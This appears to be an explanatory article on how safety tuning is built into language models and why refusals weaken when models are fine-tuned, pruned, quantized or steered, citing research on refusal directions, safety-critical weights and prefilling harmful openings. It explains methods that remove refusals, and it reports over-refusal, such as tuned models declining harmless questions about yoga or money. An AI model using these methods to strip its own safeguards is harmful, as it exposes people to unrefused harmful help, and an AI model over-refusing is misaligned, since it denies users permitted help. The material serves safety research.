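# How robust safety tuning is when a language model is modified

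## What safety tuning is and how models are changed afterwards

Safety tuning is the training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Developers apply it late, once the model can already write, program and answer questions. Companies then modify many of these models by training them further on company documents, shrinking them to run on phones, averaging their weights with those of other models or attaching an image encoder. Researchers have repeatedly found that changes like these can make a model refuse harmful requests less reliably, often while leaving its other abilities mostly intact.

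### One model from pretraining to refusal

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the training data and intermediate weights along with the finished models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the 7-billion-parameter version.

Language models are first pretrained. A program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, then on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, then on 50 billion that included many long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text as similar text tends to continue. Given the question "How do I break into a house?", it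 might write an answer or five more questions of the same sort. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Instruction tuning trains a model to respond to requests. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts next tokens, but the text now consists of requests paired with good responses. A model tuned only on general examples will usually write a guide to breaking into a house if someone asks for it. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions, read its responses to 50 malicious ones and judged 44 of the responses unsafe.

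They also ran the tuning with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples mixed in. One example pairs a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house with an apology, a statement that the assistant "cannot provide information that goes against the law", and an offer to help with something legal. Adding between 500 and 1,000 such examples was enough to make the responses substantially less harmful.

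Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that the model, according to a judge, failed to refuse or answered harmfully. Here the judge was a person, who found 44 of 50 responses unsafe, an ASR of 88%. The judge can also be a list of apology phrases, a classifier or another language model. Despite the name, in many tests nobody tries to trick the model, and the harmful request goes in exactly as written. Papers usually report ASR alongside utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks, which most measure as accuracy on standard benchmarks.

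Bianchi and colleagues found that adding safety examples caused almost no loss of utility. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, LLaMA scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000 of them. But the model with 2,000 safety examples also over-refused, treating more than half of a set of harmless questions, such as where one can shoot a photo, as if they were dangerous. Ettinger and colleagues later found a larger loss of utility. When they added safety data to a general mix and trained the older Olmo 2 on it, the average over eight benchmarks fell from 29.0 to 27.0, with nearly all of the loss in coding and in following precise instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had already named this kind of loss the alignment tax.

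For Olmo 3 itself the developers did not run safety tuning as a separate stage at all. The SFT data for the Instruct model contains about 2.15 million prompts, of which roughly 110,000, or 5%, come from three safety datasets. (The Instruct model also did not start straight from the base model. It started from a sibling that had already gone through SFT on long reasoning traces, because that raised its benchmark scores.)

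### Learning from preferences

Demonstrations show a model one good response, but not which of two passable responses is better. People also find it easier to compare responses than to write them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring the responses.

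The reward model is a second network that takes a request $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption about how that number relates to human choices. If $y_w$ is the response people preferred and $y_l$ the other one, then

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

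where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores a refusal 2 points above the housebreaking guide. The formula then gives an 88% chance that a labeller prefers the refusal. Training adjusts $r$ until it makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The last step adjusts the language model $\pi_\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

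The first term is the expected reward. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes differences between the model's output probabilities and those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model after SFT. Without this penalty, the model can drift into producing strange text for which the reward model's scores are meaningless.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution, and solved that solution for the reward. The reward comes out as $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the request. Call the part with the logarithm $s(y)$. In a comparison of two responses to the same request the extra term cancels, which leaves a loss one can compute directly from preference pairs:

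$$L = -\,\mathbb{E} \log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

Lowering the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and training gives more weight to examples that the model still ranks incorrectly.

Olmo 3 Instruct was trained with DPO on about 260,000 prompts, about 10% of them from safety datasets, and then with reinforcement learning on general chat, mathematics and code. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the published checkpoints from its training stages on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, with a Claude model as the judge. Their "unsafe rate" is the ASR on plainly worded requests.

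| Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final (after DPO and reinforcement learning) | 3.9% | 9.8% |

The base model gave unsafe responses to 39% of prompts. The other 61% may include rambling continuations as well as refusals, because the judge marks a response unsafe only if it gives substantive help. All of the improvement came from SFT. DPO then raised the unsafe rate, despite its larger share of safety prompts, and reinforcement learning did not bring it back down to the SFT level. On SORRY-Bench, the gap between 3.0% and 3.9% is about four responses, which could easily be luck. On AILuminate, which has 1,200 prompts, the gap is about sixty responses. A guess at the cause is that many of the DPO pairs set a large model's response against a small model's, and the two may differ in something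 other than caution. Latif and colleagues did not test for a cause.

### Inside the network

Olmo 3, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that Latif and colleagues also studied, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, for example. It turns each token of the input into a vector of 2,048 numbers and passes these vectors through 36 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings information from earlier positions in the text into the vector at the current position, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which then processes each position's vector separately. Each block adds its result to the existing vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It generates refusals in the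 same way as any other response.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, about 3.09 billion of them in VibeThinker-3B, and they stay the same whatever the input. Activations are the numbers the network computes for one particular input, such as the 2,048 numbers at one token position after layer 12. Pruning and quantization mostly change weights. Whether the model internally represents a request as harmful is a question about activations.

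Most of a model's weights are in matrices, and each matrix has a rank, the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix can have a rank of up to 2,048. If its rank is only 4, it reduces any input to four numbers and builds its output from those. It then equals the product of a 2,048 by 4 matrix and a 4 by 2,048 matrix, which together have 16,384 entries, compared with about 4.2 million in the full matrix.

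### What people change, and why

Who can change a model depends on who holds its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers. The weights of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can download and modify them, as CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) explains. Tests reported in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) and by CBS News showed that people can remove the refusals from downloadable models within minutes. Most modification is for other purposes.

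The most common change is more training. A hospital or a law firm, for example, fine-tunes a general model on its own records and questions so that it handles the vocabulary and format of the work. Researchers call this benign fine-tuning if the data is ordinary and harmless, and harmful fine-tuning if the data contains examples of compliance with harmful requests. Updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original matrix $W$ and learns a small addition, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices like the pair above. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ together have 0.4% as many entries as an original matrix of 2,048 by 2,048. Developers also use LoRA for safety tuning. Bianchi and colleagues trained LLaMA both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests with a rank-4 addition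 to two of the attention matrices in each layer.

Other changes make the model smaller. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers that seem to matter little, usually judged by their effect on a sample of ordinary text. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits. Storing VibeThinker-3B at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks it from about 6.2 gigabytes to about 1.5, which fits on a phone. Companies that serve models to many users also quantize them, because smaller models run on cheaper hardware.

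Early exit makes a model faster without changing its weights. The system takes its prediction from an intermediate layer and skips the later ones, on the assumption that many tokens are easy to predict and do not need every layer. Skipping those layers also removes anything they would have contributed to a refusal.

Merging combines models derived from the same original model, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. It can give one model the coding ability of the first and the Japanese of the second, for example, with almost no additional training. A language model can also be joined to an image encoder, a separate network that converts a picture into vectors of the kind the language model already processes. The result, usually after some further training, is a vision-language model that can answer questions about pictures.

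### Tuned and tested in one configuration

Developers ordinarily do their safety tuning on one version of a model, with all layers running at one numerical precision, and much of their testing covers that version too. The DPO loss, for example, depends on the model being trained only through $\pi_\theta$, the network with its current weights. Like the SFT and RLHF objectives, it has no term that penalizes a model whose refusals would disappear if someone rounded the weights or dropped a layer. Refusals may well survive such a change, but the training does not ensure that they do.

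A model's configuration can affect its safety even when its weights stay the same. Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, has a switch that makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Latif and colleagues ran the same weights with the switch off and on, and counted unsafe final answers. Turning it on raised the rate from 47.1% to 52.8% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion model. For the largest they tested, with 8 billion, the rate went from 18.3% to 20.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. They ran the two larger sizes quantized to 4 bits and warn that the full-precision originals might behave differently. Published scores often come from quantized models. Bianchi and colleagues, for instance, generated their test responses with models quantized to 8 bits.

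### Why scores from different papers do not line up

A model's safety score can depend on which requests it is tested on. In the Olmo 3 table, the same final model, scored by the same judge, has an ASR of 3.9% on one set of requests and 9.8% on the other. Different judges also disagree about the same responses, and Latif and colleagues say that absolute rates from different evaluators are not interchangeable. The choice of denominator can change the score too. VibeThinker-3B gave no final answer to more than a third of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts. Its 140 unsafe answers are 18.3% of the answers it gave but 11.7% of all the prompts, and the lower figure counts every missing answer as safe.

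Comparing attack success rates (ASRs) requires two runs that use the same requests, the same judge and the same rule for missing answers, and differ only in the modification. An ASR of 10% in one paper and 30% in another therefore does not show that the first model is safer or that the first protection method works better. Most of the useful evidence on robustness compares one model before and after a single change.

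## Where refusals are stored in the network

A language model uses the same layers for refusals as for other responses, but some of its weights may matter much more for refusing than for other tasks. If there are few such weights, a modification that happens to damage them could remove the refusals while leaving other abilities intact, which would partly explain why safety tuning is fragile. Researchers have looked for these weights by studying both the weights themselves and the activations they produce.

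### Scoring the weights

Researchers remove part of the network and see which abilities the model loses, much as scientists study brain injuries. They can't test each of 7 billion weights separately, so they first estimate what removing each one would do.

Take a request paired with a response, and let $L = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{request})$ be the loss, which is small if the model gives that response a high probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight $W$ is the rate at which $L$ changes as the weight changes slightly. Multiplying the weight by its gradient gives a rough estimate of how much $L$ would change if someone set the weight to zero. The usual importance score is the size of that product, averaged over many examples:

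$$I(W) = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\,W \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\,\right|.$$

Multiplying a weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight gives a score, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, but a weight of 5 scores zero if the loss does not depend on it. Engineers use the score to choose which weights to prune. The estimate can be wrong because the gradient can change as the weight moves to zero, and because the score does not account for changes to other weights. Researchers who use it to locate a behaviour such as refusal therefore also delete the weights and test the model.

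In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) computed the score twice for the weights of Meta's Llama-2-chat, in its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They used one set of examples that paired harmful requests with refusals and another that paired ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. They needed both because refusing also requires general abilities. To decline to list five steps for committing fraud, a model has to parse the request, recognize fraud as a crime and write a grammatical sentence. A weight that scores high on both sets probably supports these general abilities, so a better candidate for a weight that matters mainly to safety is one that scores high on the refusals and low on the ordinary answers.

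Fewer than 3% of the weights met that description. Without them, the 7B model's ASR on 100 harmful requests rose from near 0 to over 90%, while its average accuracy on six benchmarks of reading, reasoning and common sense stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. The 13B model behaved similarly. Wei and colleagues also compared the importance of larger pieces of the network instead of single weights. A matrix of rank 4,096 is a sum of 4,096 pieces of rank one, and fewer than 100 of these, about 2.5%, mattered mainly for refusals. In one run without such pieces, the model's ASR was 71% and its accuracy was still 0.58.

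That last run is better evidence than the headline figure. Three of the six benchmarks have two answer choices per question and three have four, so random guessing scores about 0.375. A fall from 0.58 to 0.5 therefore removes about 40% of the model's lead over guessing. The ASR also depends on the judge. Wei and colleagues used a list of refusal phrases, so they counted any response without one of those phrases as a success, even if it was useless.

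They then removed the weights that scored highest on the refusal examples, whether or not those weights also mattered for ordinary tasks. The 7B model stopped refusing completely, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the top-ranked piece out of 4,096 lowered accuracy to 0.38. So the weights that matter most for refusing are also weights the model needs to write anything. The 3% is what remains after subtracting those weights, and is not the share of the network that takes part in a refusal.

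Removing the weights with the lowest refusal scores left accuracy fairly stable and slightly improved the model's resistance to adversarial requests. Wei and colleagues suggest that some of these weights work against refusals. Removing only 10% of the weights at random, by contrast, lowered accuracy to below 0.5 and weakened refusals. This contrast is good evidence that the scores reflect real differences between weights.

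They also tested a more popular way of looking for safety inside a model. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the output of a single attention head, one of 1,024 in the 7B model. Probes on more than half of the heads were over 95% accurate. But removing the heads with the best probes disrupted refusals less precisely than removing the weights found by comparing scores. Information about harmfulness is available throughout the network, so a probe may find it in a head that the model doesn't use to decide whether to refuse.

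### Four kinds of unit

Wei and colleagues call single weights "neurons". Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, use the word in its more usual sense, for a unit that has a whole row or column of a weight matrix. They also use a different score, which is high for a unit whose activation varies a lot across a set of examples and whose outgoing weights are large. A unit with nearly the same output for every input can do little to distinguish inputs. They scored each unit on safety examples and on utility examples and sorted the units into four groups. Safety units matter mainly for refusing, utility units matter mainly for ordinary tasks, complex units contribute to both, and redundant units contribute to neither.

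Li and Kim checked the sorting by removing one group at a time from Llama-2-7B-Chat and from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. Accuracy is again averaged over the six benchmarks that Wei and colleagues used. The system prompt is text a developer places before the conversation, for example to tell the model how to behave.

| Units removed | Share of units | Accuracy | ASR with system prompt | ASR without |
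| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Llama-2-7B-Chat** | | | | |
| None | – | 58.3% | 3% | 18% |
| Safety | 1.3% | 56.9% | 19% | 84% |
| Utility | 13.3% | 42.7% | 23% | 48% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5% | 6% | 19% |
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | | | | |
| None | – | 61.2% | 2% | 29% |
| Safety | 1.4% | 57.6% | 80% | 93% |
| Utility | 6.8% | 44.4% | 16% | 24% |
| Redundant | 6.6% | 60.8% | 1% | 24% |

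Removing the safety units lowered Llama-2's accuracy by less than two points but eliminated most of the refusals it gave without a system prompt. Removing more than ten times as many redundant units hardly changed its refusals, so the amount of damage can't explain the loss. Removing the utility units reduced both models' accuracy to near chance. It also raised Llama-2's attack success rate without a system prompt from 18% to 48%, which fits Wei and colleagues' explanation that a model too damaged to write properly can't write a proper refusal either.

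The system prompt made a large difference to Llama-2. With a system prompt but without its safety units, it failed on only 19% of harmful requests, so the other 98.7% of its units could evidently still produce refusals when the prompt encouraged them. Llama-3 recovered much less, failing on 80%. This difference, which Li and Kim's experiment does not explain, is a good reason not to treat either model as typical.

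The share of safety units, 1.3% or 1.4%, depends on the cut-offs Li and Kim chose. They tried several and settled on the ones that best separated the two kinds of damage. The share also can't be compared with Wei and colleagues' 3%, which counts weights chosen by a different score. Complex units were by far the largest group, at about 71% of Llama-2. Li and Kim concluded only that safety alignment is "relying on (not constructed by)" a small set of safety units.

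### Directions in the activations

Researchers study a model's activations to see how it handles a particular request. In Llama-2 7B, the activation at one token position is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow in that space. If $x$ is the activation and $\hat r$ is an arrow of length one, then $x \cdot \hat r$ measures how far the activation lies along the arrow. A refusal direction is an arrow for which this number tends to be high when the model is about to refuse and low when it is about to comply. Researchers look for one by comparing activations on requests the model refuses with activations on requests it complies with.

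*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one such direction in each of 13 open chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model with the direction strengthened declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

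The result drew a lot of attention for its simplicity, but it had an exception from the start. With the direction suppressed, all three Llama-2 models still withheld harmful answers to more than three quarters of requests when their default system prompt was in place. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, although Arditi and colleagues doubt that its wording is the whole explanation. Li and Kim found much the same thing in Llama-2 by deleting units rather than suppressing a direction, so the exception is unlikely to be an artifact of either method.

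A later paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025), compared activations at two positions in the prompt. Chat models receive each request inside a template, which adds a few special tokens after the request to mark where it ends and the response begins. Activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the template tokens after it clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. The two groupings often matched, but they differed when a model refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one. Leaving out the closing template tokens reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B, which suggests that refusal depends partly on processing at those positions.

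The clusters alone could be a coincidence of how Zhao and colleagues chose their examples, so they also changed the model's activations directly. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model refuse, as could pushing them along the refusal direction. But the two pushes led to opposite responses in a task designed to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. If recognizing harm and declining to help are separate steps, a modification could break the second and leave the first intact. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals, has stopped it from refusing.

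Refusal itself may also involve more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They started from several perpendicular arrows $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and considered every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

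These combinations form a cone. With two arrows, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone they found and tested whether each affected refusals. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The direction Arditi and colleagues identified is therefore one of many that would have worked.

### One knob, many ways of refusing

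Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. A request may be too vague, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as a person with a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate refusal directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that are the same and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values in Gemma-2-9B were between 0.4 and 0.6, with some pairs close to 0. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled directions for vague or impossible requests.

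Even so, strengthening almost any of the 11 directions had the same effect on how often the models refused. In Gemma, refusal rates rose to 92–100% on harmful requests and 93–100% on harmless ones. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which did almost nothing. But the wording of the refusals varied by direction. A direction taken from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is a machine, while one taken from incomplete requests produced short statements of confusion.

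The overlap between the directions may help explain why the refusal rates are similar. Two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 is a large overlap. Pushing an activation 10 units along one direction also moves it 5 units along the other. The rates also can't differ much when a model refuses nearly everything, although Joad and colleagues report the same pattern at weaker settings.

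They looked for the overlap with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features appeared in refusals of every category and formed a shared core. Many others, such as a feature for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or two categories. Suppressing a direction was more selective than strengthening one. Suppressing a direction estimated from a single category mostly failed to stop refusals in the full mix of categories, while suppressing one estimated from all 11 worked much more broadly. Arditi and colleagues may have seen one direction because they worked with harmful requests, where the shared core and the safety features appear together.

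### The weights behind harmful answers

A refusal withholds an answer that the model could otherwise have written. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that produce that answer. They used the same product of weight and gradient but kept its sign, which separates weights that make a harmful response more likely from those that make it less likely. They then removed weights that supported harmful responses and mattered little for ordinary ones.

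Orgad and colleagues made harmful answers much rarer in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, by removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights. In the Llama model, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights out of 8 billion. They tested the models under attacks that normally get past refusals. A judge scored responses for usable harmful content, so a response did not count as harmful just because it lacked an apology. Some pruned models went back to refusing partway through a harmful answer. When the researchers had also disabled refusals, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text.

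Deleting weights identified from requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer depend partly on the same weights. The controls make this result more convincing than a single deletion experiment would be. Deleting random weights of similar size and location did not have the same effect. The method also could not remove factual knowledge without wider damage, which shows that it does not find a separable set of weights for everything it is applied to.

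The separation is still imperfect. Pruning harmed instruction following more than any other ability, and the pruned models refused more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about money. Further training on harmful examples restored much of the lost ability, so the knowledge behind the answers was still there.

Orgad and colleagues also found that models could lose one safety-related ability and keep others. A model without the weights for harmful answers could still recognize a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. A model that had lost its ability to refuse could still write harmful answers. Generating harmful answers, refusing requests, detecting harm and explaining it relied on largely different sets of weights. Refusal depended on a short run of neighbouring layers, while harmful answers depended on weights spread more widely through the network.

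Safety training seems to produce much of this structure. In base models, Orgad and colleagues usually could not reduce harmful answers without a comparable loss of other abilities. In the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, they found that the harmful-answer weights looked separable after supervised fine-tuning, but the separation vanished when they disabled refusals. From the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage on, the separation remained even with refusals disabled. Yet Latif and colleagues found that the same DPO stage made Olmo give unsafe answers slightly more often, so examining the weights cannot replace measuring refusals.

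### Is safety a detachable filter?

Safety tuning does not necessarily add a filter to the base model that modifications then remove. Such a filter would be a single part that every refusal depends on, and the rest of the network would work just as well without it.

At least some refusal behaviour is modular. Removing 1.3% of Llama-2's units eliminated most of its refusals when it had no system prompt, and the model kept nearly all of its accuracy. But with a system prompt, Llama-2 still refused even after its safety units were removed or its refusal direction was suppressed. In a recorded talk in February 2026, Orgad said that she and her colleagues could not prune away all of a model's refusals "without hurting the model completely". This is probably because refusing depends partly on ordinary language ability, which can't be removed without breaking the model. The weights that Wei and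 colleagues ranked highest turned out to be essential for all language.

Deletion experiments can also show only that a behaviour needs a part of the network, not that the part produces the behaviour alone. Orgad and colleagues make this point about their own result. When they kept only the weights they had identified and set the rest to zero, the model collapsed. Strengthening a refusal direction does produce refusals, but it does so inside an intact network that can already write them, so it doesn't show that the direction is sufficient by itself.

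Different methods may also locate refusals in different places. Orgad and colleagues compared two sets of refusal weights in Llama-3.1-8B, one found with Wei and colleagues' method and one with their own. Removing either set had similar effects, yet the sets overlapped by only 0.02%. It is hard to tell from this figure whether refusals have at least two nearly unrelated locations, because one method removes about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. If 0.02% is the number of shared weights divided by the number in the two sets combined, as in the overlap measure used elsewhere in the paper, then about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one. Orgad and colleagues also cite Ponkshe and colleagues (2026), who looked for cleanly separable safety subspaces in the weights and found none.

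Even if researchers correctly locate the part of a network that produces refusals, a later modification may weaken refusals by changing other parts. When Wei and colleagues froze safety-critical weights during fine-tuning, refusals usually weakened anyway, perhaps because the model had learned to bypass the frozen weights. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are similarly cautious about the idea that safety training changes what a model says more than what it represents. They class such accounts as hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

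These studies also cover a narrow range of models. Wei and colleagues tested only Llama-2-chat, and the largest model in Orgad and colleagues' main experiments had 32 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion or more parameters, where extra circuitry might separate the directions they found. Orgad and colleagues did find, though, that the weights behind harmful answers became easier to separate as models grew.

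## Why safety training changes so little of the model

Researchers can delete weights to find which parts of a finished model its refusals depend on. They can also find what safety tuning changed by running a base model and its aligned version on the same text and comparing their outputs. In chat models from 2023 and 2024, most of the difference on harmful requests was in the first few words of the response. One explanation is that a refusal needs little more than the right opening phrase. Another is that the model only has to learn to choose between helping and refusing. A third is that there is too little tuning data to outweigh what the model learned in pretraining.

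### The opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They used 330 harmful requests, each followed by a harmful answer that another model had written. At every position in the answer, they compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears as the penalty in RLHF. If $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, then the divergence at position $k$ is

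$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Suppose the aligned model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and the base model does so 5% of the time. If we group all other openings together as a single alternative, the divergence at the first token, $D_1$, is about 2.8. If the aligned model gives some word twenty tokens later a probability of 60% and the base model gives it 55%, the divergence there is only about 0.005.

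In both model families, the aligned model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than later on. So once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted the next words much as the base model did.

This matters because the probability of a whole answer is a product. For a harmful answer $h$ with first token $h_1$,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

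Suppose a base model, asked how to break into a house, begins its response with "Here" 70% of the time, and 90% of those responses become a usable guide. The model then gives a guide in 63% of its responses. If safety tuning lowers the probability of "Here" to 0.1% but leaves the 90% unchanged, the model gives a guide in fewer than one response in a thousand and passes an ordinary safety test. If a later modification then raises the probability of "Here" to 50%, the model will give a guide in 45% of its responses, although nothing else about it has changed.

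The real models behaved much like this example. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers when it wrote its own opening, but when given the start of a harmful answer, it continued the answer about half the time.

An opening phrase can also make an untuned model look safe. The aligned Llama-2 model began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base models start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. With only "I apologize", about 14% were still harmful. The pretraining data presumably contains enough refusals for a base model to complete one once it has been started. Safety tuning can therefore get most of its measured improvement by making a few opening phrases more likely.

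### Why the start changes most

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) don't write half of a bomb recipe and then refuse to continue, so the model never sees a refusal that starts late. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses that the language model generates. Once the language model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

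The SFT loss also tends to concentrate training on the first few tokens of a response. The gradient on a target token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, $1 - p$ is 0.98. A few words later, after "I apologize, but I", it may already give "cannot" a probability of 97%, so $1 - p$ is only 0.03. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, in both SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), the useful gradient stays concentrated on the early tokens if the model already tends to continue a response the way it began. Each update leaves the later predictions nearly unchanged, so this condition still roughly holds for the next update.

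*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) emphasizes the structure of the loss more than the data. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that process them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only its own term. This may well be part of the cause, but it can't be the whole cause. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, its divergence from the base model rose substantially at later positions, although only the examples had changed and the loss still went through the tokens in order.

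Ordinary chat models commit to a decision in their opening words, which is probably why versions with and without safety training diverge most there. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request and commit to a decision before it replies. In that model, the divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the replacement.

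A model can also still represent a request as harmful late in an answer, even when the divergence there is small. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a test in which researchers inserted, partway through a response, the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Using the activations at those tokens, a linear classifier could easily separate harmful from harmless responses, even deep into a response. The signal was much weaker at the tokens the model had generated. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that refusal depends partly on processing at the template tokens. Aligned models apparently still have the information needed to stop, but it has little effect on the next word.

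### Learning a single choice

Li and Kim's Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis concerns what a model learns from safety tuning. A model that can write a guide to burglary must already have the knowledge and reasoning ability to do so. According to the hypothesis, tuning teaches such a model which "reasoning direction" to take, in effect classifying each request as one to fulfil or one to refuse, and gives it a small set of standard refusals.

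The hypothesis is a narrower version of one by Zhou and colleagues, who suggested that models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches them a format for responses. Li and Kim thought the broader claim was hard to test, because a tuned model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may lack the knowledge or may only have laid out its work badly. They avoided this by considering only models that can already carry out the harmful request.

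To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained two versions each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. One version learned to follow instructions from about a thousand general examples, with 13 safety-related ones removed. The other also received safety training. They gave both versions a harmful request in three forms: on its own, followed by the start of a refusal, and followed by the start of a compliant answer. They measured the cosine distance between the activations (hidden states) for the plain request and those for each of the other two forms, over roughly the first ten generated tokens.

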